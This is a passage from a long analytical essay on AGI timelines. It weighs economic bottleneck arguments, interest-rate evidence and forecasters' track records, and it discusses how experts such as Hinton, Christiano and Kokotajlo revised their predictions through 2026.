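But double-digit growth doesn't require all of these assumptions. In the table above, growth is 17.5% a year if 80% of work becomes free within ten years, even without faster research. The assumptions are also linked, because an AI able to automate research would speed up automation elsewhere. Multiplying their separate probabilities therefore understates how likely the explosion is.

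Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Many people who expect AGI would expect them to win. Someone who thinks the desk system will go on sale in 2032 could take their side of the bet and still reject the essay's claim about the years to 2041.

### AI as a normal technology

The most influential argument about timing comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates AI methods, the applications built on them, and the adoption of those applications. They argue that each moves at its own speed and that the economy changes only at the end of the process, over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

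In the case of the desk system, the model exists in 2032. By 2034 a software company has built a product around it that handles one court's filing rules. A large firm buys the product in 2036, after its insurer agrees, and spends several more years deciding what work its junior lawyers should do. Factories were also slow to adopt electricity. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about half of the power in American factories around 1920, because owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit.

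*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) discusses Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote a detailed forecast in 2021 of AI up to 2026. His predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong in direction. This is one case, but it is direct evidence that knowing what AI can do isn't enough to predict its social effects.

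In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that their framework applied even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI come from laws, firms and habits rather than the technology itself. Their claim was narrower by July 2026, when Narayanan told a machine learning conference that the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurred (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and that he and Kapoor are "not AI skeptics".

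The exception matters because it covers most of what people who expect AGI soon believe will happen. Three months later, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. A doubling is some way short of a discontinuity, but it makes one easier to imagine.

The comparison with electricity is also imperfect, because factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild, while a law firm can use a new model through computers it already owns. Much of the delay in adopting software comes from desk work that AGI could do, such as connecting systems, writing procedures and training staff. But AGI couldn't make a legislature change a licensing law faster, or make a nervous client trust it. So the essay gives good reasons to expect a lag of some years after AGI, but a lag of decades would have to come mostly from law and people's preferences.

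### What the 2026 figures show

Programming is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI first. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

The bottleneck formula fits these numbers. If coding was about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast, while deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. Even instant coding would then raise releases by at most 56%. This estimate is rough, since 180% is the top of the range and writing more code isn't the same as writing it faster.

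The flat downloads show something different, a shortage of people who want more software. That supports Moll and Imas's doubts about spending.

US employment figures have not been dramatic. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers let go more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centers employed 319,000 more people than its trend would suggest.

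Layoffs are an incomplete measure of AI's effect on jobs, because a firm that uses AI instead of hiring graduates lays nobody off. Low job growth doesn't prove that firms are doing this, since reduced immigration also slows it.

Big banks forecast US growth of between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027, down from 2.6% in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*. Goldman's chief US economist doesn't expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028. Elon Musk, by contrast, guessed in September that AI would roughly double growth to 4% in 2027, "maybe even more", according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*. These forecasts differ enough that one of them will look clearly wrong within about a year.

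The 2026 figures are good evidence about AI that does part of a job, but much weaker evidence about AGI, because AGI would also handle testing, approvals and much of the decision-making.

### If AI does the remaining work too

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that growth should speed up if AI keeps advancing through the remaining tasks. Under fixed proportions, output doubles each time the work left to people halves. It doubles between 80% and 90% automation and again between 90% and 95%, so the last tasks matter most. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), disagrees with Jones mainly over this continued automation. Jones's fastest scenario, in the version under discussion, had growth of 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, predicting that automation will happen "earlier than [Jones is] willing to imagine". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists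 and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the gap between the two camps largely to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

Physical work is the biggest problem for this reply. AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it could still leave nursing, plumbing and building to people, and only robots would change that. Making enough robots might not be the hard part, since 80 million of them at 70 kilograms each would weigh about as much as the new cars the world makes in two weeks. But they would need precise parts that car factories don't make and skills that nobody has yet given them, as the record of robots on factory floors shows. People who expect AGI to bring explosive growth quickly usually assume it will solve robotics within a few years.

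A preference for human workers is a weaker obstacle to rapid growth than it seems. Suppose people insist that humans do 5% of the work for ever, as teachers, priests and footballers. Output could then rise at most twentyfold, and reaching that ceiling over 20 years would take growth of 16% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that large pockets of work kept for people by regulation or taste limit how rich the economy can eventually become, but leave room for massive gains on the way. The 5% figure would be too low if people, once richer, wanted much more human attention than they buy today.

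Other replies are based on AI's effect on invention. In most models of economic growth, ideas come from people, and the number of people doesn't rise just because the economy gets richer. If AI can do research, a richer economy can run more AI researchers, who find more ideas, which make it richer still. Doubling the machines and the AI workers doubles output even without new ideas, and new ideas raise it further. This is why growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people at most or all tasks, as Erdil and Besiroglu found.

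Economists answer that research has bottlenecks too, such as experiments that can't be sped up. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* shows that these can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas. Jones and Tonetti allow for both effects in one number, which measures how large a further gain each gain in output produces through research and investment. If the number is below 1, each further gain is smaller than the last and growth settles down, but if it is above 1, the gains get larger and growth accelerates.

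Their rough formula for this number is (0.5% + 1.43*a*) / 3%, where *a* is the yearly rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. For private business, *a* is 1.7% and the result is just under 1. For computers, *a* is 4% and the result is about 2. Growth becomes explosive when *a* passes 1.75%, so private business has historically been just below the threshold. If ChatGPT had overstated automation by a factor of two, the result for private business would be about 0.57, and long-run growth per person would be only 1.3%. The model is a good guide to which facts matter, but nobody can measure *a* precisely enough to say whether the economy is above or below the threshold.

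Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that anyone can adjust, puts explosive growth much earlier. It combines the growth of computing power, better algorithms, automation and investment. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, annual growth in GATE may exceed 20% when AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, though exceeding 30% takes automation of 50% to 70%. The result surprised Epoch's researchers. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, making 30% of them free raises output by 43% at most, which is 20% a year only if the whole gain comes within two years. So GATE's early explosive growth must come from rapid automation, heavy investment and easier substitution between tasks, and a reader who doubts those has no reason to accept it.

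Erdil and Besiroglu, despite their reputation as optimists, think explosive growth this century is only "about as likely as not" if AI automates nearly everything, and that nobody should be highly confident of it. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), written by a skeptic, notes that Jones and Tonetti's model can produce either ordinary growth or an explosion, depending on the assumptions. The writer thinks both sides' arguments are weak. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster initially gave a 5% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the median AI expert gave 25%. After months of exchanging arguments, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the AI experts' was still 25%.

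### What interest rates suggest

Investors might know better than either group, since they lose money when they are wrong. In a 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. People who expect to be far richer in 2040 have little reason to save now and would rather borrow and spend, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either, so rates should rise in that case too.

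In a standard formula, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus their expected growth times a number that is often close to 1. If that number is 1 and impatience is 1%, expected growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were far below 11%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

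The argument draws a simple inference from markets, but economists no longer agree even on whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. If AI mostly gives people more of what they already buy, they may save less, which would raise rates. If it promises an expensive treatment in 2040 that adds twenty healthy years, they may save more to pay for it, which would lower rates.

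Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has found both that AGI could raise interest rates and that it could lower them. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he found that rates would rise well before AI took over most work, in a model where the richest households end up controlling the most AI. In a newer paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), he gives households different prospects and finds that the safe interest rate can fall to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. This could happen if, for example, workers who expect AGI to take their jobs and give the gains to shareholders want safe savings, however fast the economy is growing.

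The evidence from actual bond prices is also unclear. Andrews and Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term US yields fell around the releases of leading language models in 2023 and 2024, ending up 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. On the original argument, investors responded to each new model by expecting less growth or less danger. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) shows that yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around a typical release of a closed model and rose by about as much around a typical release of an open model, which anyone can download. The total effect across both kinds is hard to distinguish from zero.

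Real yields rose in 2026. The Indian brokerage Dolat Capital, in a report The Tribune covered in September, attributed the rise in yields to heavy government borrowing, policy changes in Japan, and spending on infrastructure and defence. Rates can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to AGI.

Calm bond markets should still count as some evidence against near-term AGI. Suppose they are twice as likely if AGI is far off as if it is near, which is about the largest ratio the conflicting models support. Chloe's 60% chance of AGI by 2035 would then fall to 43%, and Ben's 10% to about 5%, which is still fifty times Ana's figure.

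## Forecasting records, changes of mind and the weight of expert opinion

Bond traders lose money when they are wrong, so their calm about AGI carries some weight. People who name a date for AGI usually lose nothing, so their opinions need another check, most obviously how well they have predicted AI so far. That record covers only a few years and consists mostly of test scores, but it is a better way to tell groups of experts apart than their job titles.

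### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. This is how likely each group had thought the actual results on four tests of AI:

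| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists | Specialists' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

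The last column shows how far each result should shift a reader's trust from one group to the other. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the two groups equally likely to have the right picture of AI progress. After the Olympiad result, that person should put the odds at 3.7 to 1 in favor of the specialists, a probability of 79%. Multiplying all four ratios gives 65 to 1, or 98%, but that counts much the same surprise several times, because all four results came from one wave of progress in language models.

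This shift in trust has only a small effect on the forecast for AGI. Tournament participants also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters put it at 1% and the specialists at 9%. Weighting the groups equally gives 5%, and weighting them 79 to 21 in favor of the specialists gives 7.3%. No weighting can give more than 9%, even though the Olympiad result surprised both groups badly.

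Each group should therefore also have changed its own view of how fast AI is progressing. Suppose the specialists had given a 10% chance that AI was on a fast path, where a gold medal by 2025 was 50% likely, and a 90% chance that it was on a slow path, where a medal was 4% likely. Their overall chance of a medal would be 8.6%, and after the medal their chance of the fast path would rise to 0.05 / 0.086, or 58%. Suppose the superforecasters had given the fast path a 2% chance and thought a medal only 1.3% likely on the slow path, which together make their 2.3%. Their chance of the fast path would rise to 44%. These paths are invented, but any similar split gives a large change.

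The specialists may have forecast AI progress better because they were more optimistic about technology in general, not because they understood AI better. That optimism would also explain why they did worse on hydrogen and carbon capture. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, the specialists by more. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100.

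The typical participant also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but still no better than the algorithm. That lends some support to extrapolating METR's trend, though the tournament was easy for such algorithms because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or numbers that change slowly.

### Eighteen months of scores

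Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and in October 2026 compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
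| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. According to Todd, it would have been reasonable to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

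The largest error was in mathematics, at 28 years. Todd had given a result of that kind only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd blames his own misses on two errors. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the old one. He also thought about scores in percentage points when growth was closer to proportional, meaning that a rise from 2% to 4% was as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

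Todd chose which forecasts to score, and finding that AI is moving fast suits what he had already argued. But the results are public, and he included his own failures. There is also evidence from people who were among the most enthusiastic about AI.

At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had found it through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. A year later Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For a set of machine learning problems on which a human expert scores 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the actual score was 1.13. The median forecast was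 seven points too high on a programming test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

They did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They thought 2% of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, which it did.

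People in this survey who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, though the difference could be chance. Similar accuracy makes sense if the two groups disagree mostly about what the tests mean. Ege Erdil, who thinks AGI is decades away, and Eli Lifland, who thinks it is near, could agree on next year's scores and still disagree about whether high scores bring HLMI much closer. A good record on benchmarks is therefore a much weaker reason to trust someone's date for AGI than to trust their forecasts of next year's benchmarks.

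### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo has put more of his predictions in writing than almost anyone else in the debate. His 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted AI's development year by year, well before ChatGPT. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't check the date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of what followed. The writer of that post isn't neutral, because he had volunteered to help with Kokotajlo's next scenario, but he does list Kokotajlo's errors. Kokotajlo expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda, which didn't arrive.

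Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 the group published "AI 2027", a scenario in which coding agents speed up AI research enough to cause an intelligence explosion in 2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The writers thought this was the single most likely scenario, but the midpoint of their forecasts was later.

The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on a programming benchmark had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue rate was $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. They also admitted clear misses, such as the prediction that the Chinese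 government would merge the country's AI projects, which it apparently hasn't done.

An average like this can hide the number that matters most. Second Thoughts objected that the speed-up of AI research, which drives the scenario, was at only 17% of its predicted level when the average stood at 65%. Benchmark scores and data centers made up most of the rest of the average. In November METR published its study of Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up it implied was five months ahead of the scenario. Either the speed-up rose sharply in less than a year or one of the estimates was badly off, and both estimates are rough.

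Ramez Naam thinks the forecasts are still far too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could do with 80% success grew much more slowly than either "AI 2027" or an extension of METR's chart predicts. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published figures of the same quality. The best evidence that the scenario is ahead of schedule and the best evidence that it is behind therefore come from different companies, and both could be right.

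### Predictions that came too soon

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel prize, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. American hospitals now employ more radiologists than they did then. In 2025 he said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. His mistake illustrates the bottleneck argument. He was wrong more about the job than about the skill of reading images, since radiologists also talk to doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility.

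Business leaders have made the boldest failed forecasts. Elon Musk said in late 2024 that a system smarter than most people would exist by the end of 2025, as Gizmodo recalled a year later. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents did arrive, but any effect on output was hard to find. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By his account it was doing so in parts of the company that autumn, but its share was far lower across the industry.

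Amodei also made a larger prediction that is now reaching its deadline. In January 2025 he expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic gave the US government a similar date. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, restates the claim in testable form and judges it unlikely to come true, but credits the company for making a prediction at all.

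Forecasts that AI would have modest economic effects have done well. Most forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or growth by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds none. A forecast in early 2025 that AI would advance rapidly with little effect on the economy would have been correct.

That deserves some credit, though less than it seems. In the 2022 tournament, an algorithm that assumed nothing would change also beat the typical participant. Predicting little change over two years is easy when most years bring little, and a forecaster who always does so will look reliable until a large change happens.

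### Who has changed their minds, and why

In 2023 several people who had built or studied AI for decades said they had been wrong about how far off human-level AI was.

Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but cut his estimate to five to 20 years. His main reason was that digital networks might learn better than brains do, because thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and then share all of it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told the US Senate in July that researchers like him had shortened their estimates from decades or centuries to years or decades. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had mastered language much sooner than he expected.

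Douglas Hofstadter, who had once thought that championship chess would need general intelligence, said that year that he no longer expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years. Unlike most business leaders, he had nothing to sell, and his new view went against decades of his own writing.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged it unlikely that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. It also lowered the chance of full automation of AI research by then, mainly because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. But it added that the same steady progress might make full automation by 2033 more likely, because a trend that keeps going is easier to trust.

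The AI Futures Project also pushed its forecast back in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because the team now expected AI to help less with research before that point. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing The Guardian, quotes Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, who thought many people had pushed their dates back that year after realizing how uneven AI's abilities were.

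On the forecasting website Metaculus, the average estimate of the time until AGI, defined to include robotic skills, fell from about 50 years to about five in the four years to early 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. By the end of 2025, the median forecast had moved later, from about 2031 to about 2033.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again, though by much less than they had shifted in November. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the move to new models, METR's revised tests, and Kokotajlo's personal judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive. He lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one.

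| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's midpoint | Lifland's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AI can replace a company's programmers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AI can replace a company's programmers | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before METR's report | AI can replace a company's researchers | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 10, 2026 | AI can replace a company's researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

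The November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's team named METR's report as the biggest single cause. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and later ran safety work at the US government's AI institute, had a reputation for caution. In 2022 he gave AI an 8% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. In 2023 he estimated a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun, as shorthand for technology far beyond ours. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast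 With Paul Christiano* (2026).

Christiano gave two reasons for his latest change of mind: METR's report and the results AI had achieved in mathematics and computer science. He estimated that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but companies are also spending far more on automating it. His argument is an analogy, and its strength depends largely on how much the messiness matters.

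### Whether they should have moved sooner

Mowshowitz thinks these forecasters updated in the right direction but months late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster research for some time and anyone listening should have expected roughly what METR reported. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

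A theorem supports this complaint. If your probabilities are consistent, you can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction on average, so someone who expects to revise a probability in one direction should do it now. Suppose Lifland had thought it 90% likely that METR's report would raise his probability of some event to 40%. Then his probability before reading it should already have been at least 0.9 × 40%, or 36%.

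But a few moves in the same direction aren't enough to show that someone is reacting too slowly. The team moved its dates earlier in April, slightly earlier in August and much earlier in November. If a coin toss had decided each direction, all three would still match a quarter of the time. Mowshowitz also worries about the opposite mistake. He thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default, while he puts the chance of AI that can replace human researchers that year at somewhat under 50%.

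Skeptics reply that the most important evidence is not public. Anthropic removed it from METR's report, and one skeptic of an intelligence explosion wrote that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the most alarmed people at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. OpenAI, which released richer data two weeks later, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one.

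This is a good reason for a reader to change their view less than METR did, but not to leave it unchanged. Someone who thinks METR is competent and honest should treat the report as testimony, even though METR can't show the evidence behind it. Lifland's team did much the same, qualifying its headline calculation with "if they're right". But given the reply, the forecasters who then changed their views shouldn't each count as a separate source of evidence.

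### How much an opinion adds

The usual objection to expert opinion about AGI is that the experts have a financial interest in it. Amodei, Altman and Musk raise funds from investors who believe AGI is coming, so they have reason to say so whether or not it's true. Suppose a chief executive would call AGI near with 90% probability if it were near and with 75% probability if it weren't. Hearing that claim multiplies the odds that AGI is near by only 1.2, so Ben, who gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance, should move to about 12%. If someone with nothing to gain would make the claim with 90% probability if AGI were near and 30% if it weren't, the factor is 3 and Ben should move to 25%.

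People's interests are harder to judge outside the companies. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, but he doesn't work for OpenAI and is asking the industry to slow down, which does little to promote it. One member of the "AI 2027" team is a venture capitalist whose fund invested early in Anthropic. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, by contrast, he refused to promise not to criticize it, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

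METR takes no money from AI companies, and none of its staff held shares in Anthropic when it wrote its report. But it depends on AI companies giving it access, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at them. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. METR has since changed its rules so that someone in that position would have to step aside.

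When forecasters have a track record, it is better evidence of their reliability than their motives are. Company leaders have the strongest motive to exaggerate and superforecasters have almost none, yet in Todd's scoring the company leaders were closer to the truth. Anyone who ignored all the companies' predictions because they profit from them would have forecast the past 18 months badly.

Self-selection is a subtler problem, and it affects even sincere people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers think AGI is near, and 50 of them start working full time on forecasting it or trying to make it safe because it seems urgent. Nine of the other 900 do the same. Then 50 of the 59 people working on the question full time, or 85%, think AGI is near, compared with 10% of the field. AI Digest's survey has this problem, since the agreement among its 421 respondents that HLMI is near mostly reflects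 who reads the newsletter.

Likewise, people who think AGI is a fantasy rarely spend years studying when it will arrive. So the full-time forecasters know more about the subject than their critics, but the fact that most of them agree is weak evidence.

Forecasters also defer to one another. Kokotajlo's reading of the data suggested that the benefit programmers get from AI was doubling about every three and a half months. He used five months in his forecast, partly because he was deferring to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher whose formula for the value of research labor appears in several of these estimates. Deferring to people you respect usually makes a forecast more accurate, but it also means that three such forecasts provide less evidence than three independent ones. On Metaculus, forecasters can see the crowd's answer while they decide on their own.

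The clearest case of shared sources came in November. On his way to brief the leaders of the European Union, Hinton said he had been telling people AI might become smarter than us within ten years, but that Christiano now talked about 18 months. "And that's terrifying," he said, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Christiano, Lifland and Kokotajlo had all changed their views partly because of METR's report. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano. News readers that month saw five alarmed experts, but because of these connections, their opinions were much weaker evidence than five independent ones would have been.

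If the five had each reached the same view from separate evidence worth a factor of 3, the combined factor would be 3⁵, or 243, but if they were all relaying one report, it would still be 3. The actual factor is above 3, since Christiano also cited the mathematics and Kokotajlo had his own models, but it's much closer to 3 than to 243.

Even the scoring comes from a small group of people. Lifland co-founded AI Digest, which ran the 2025 survey, and the AI Futures Project helped write Epoch AI's review of it. Cotra came third among the survey's forecasters. Anyone can look up a benchmark result, so these ties don't make the scores wrong, but the same people chose many of the questions.

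The skeptics share sources too, as the economists who borrowed Acemoglu's inputs do.

### Why argument has not produced agreement

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that specialists and superforecasters did not reach an agreed answer in the 2022 tournament. The tournament was partly a test of whether people with different information would converge if they talked for long enough. The organizers put them in teams, paid them for accuracy and for persuading others, and expected the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgment to produce agreement.

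The Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in case the participants hadn't tried hard enough. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the follow-up, which involved 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Participants spent between 20 and 80 hours on each other's arguments and looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would shift their views. Almost nobody changed their mind. Even the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

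The study was about catastrophe, not when AGI will arrive. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100, so they weren't arguing about whether something like AGI would come this century. The study therefore doesn't prove that nobody can settle when AGI will arrive. New evidence on that question comes in every month, and the forecasters in the table above changed their dates three times in 2026.

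The institute's proposed explanation is that the two groups began with different beliefs about the world, well beyond AI. Skeptics tended to think that dramatic claims need very strong evidence and that the world usually adapts. The worried group tended to think that creating something more capable than ourselves is dangerous unless someone shows otherwise.

On this account, people can go on disagreeing without anyone being stubborn, as Bayes' rule shows. If both groups see the same evidence and agree that it multiplies the odds of catastrophe by five, the worried group moves from 20% to 56% and the skeptics move from 0.12% to 0.6%. Both have reacted identically, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 55. The skeptics would need evidence worth a factor of about 208 to reach the 20% where the worried group started. That is roughly four independent surprises, each as strong a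 piece of evidence about catastrophe as the Olympiad medal was about whose picture of AI to trust.

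## What separates reasoned skepticism from dismissal

Two people can weigh the same evidence honestly and still disagree widely, so a low probability for AGI doesn't by itself show that someone has dismissed the idea. We have to look at how they arrived at that estimate.

### Williams's responsible skeptic

In November 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams described what he calls responsible skeptics, who start by accepting how fast AI is improving. They don't call today's systems parrots or fancy autocomplete, deny that AI can do things it already does or clearly will do soon, or announce that deep learning, the method behind current AI, is about to stall. Above all, they don't assume that human abilities depend on some mysterious process that no machine could reproduce.

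Reasoned skeptics doubt the speed and scale of what comes next. They think AI might speed up its own development less than enthusiasts expect, superhuman systems might be brilliant at some things and poor at others, and society might change only gradually. Williams largely shares these doubts and says the psychologist Steven Pinker and Arvind Narayanan hold them responsibly.

Williams also criticizes his fellow skeptics. He knows of no decisive argument against people who expect superintelligence soon, so skeptics have to accept that those people may be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He adds that winning the argument about speed and scale doesn't refute the other side's view of where AI is heading.

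That last point proves less than Williams suggests. Herbert Simon was right about the direction in 1960, when he expected machines to be able to take over every human function in organizations within 25 years, but anyone who planned a career around his date would have made a bad mistake. Many decisions depend mostly on speed. The lack of a knockdown argument is a bigger problem for skeptics, because it also limits how confident they can be about speed.

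### Toner on "long" timelines

The skeptics' own forecasts have changed as well. Helen Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, looked back at what the two sides used to say. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in her opening paragraphs that in 2016 one writer needed 8,500 words to justify a chance of more than 10% that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. (Someone shared those paragraphs on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*.)

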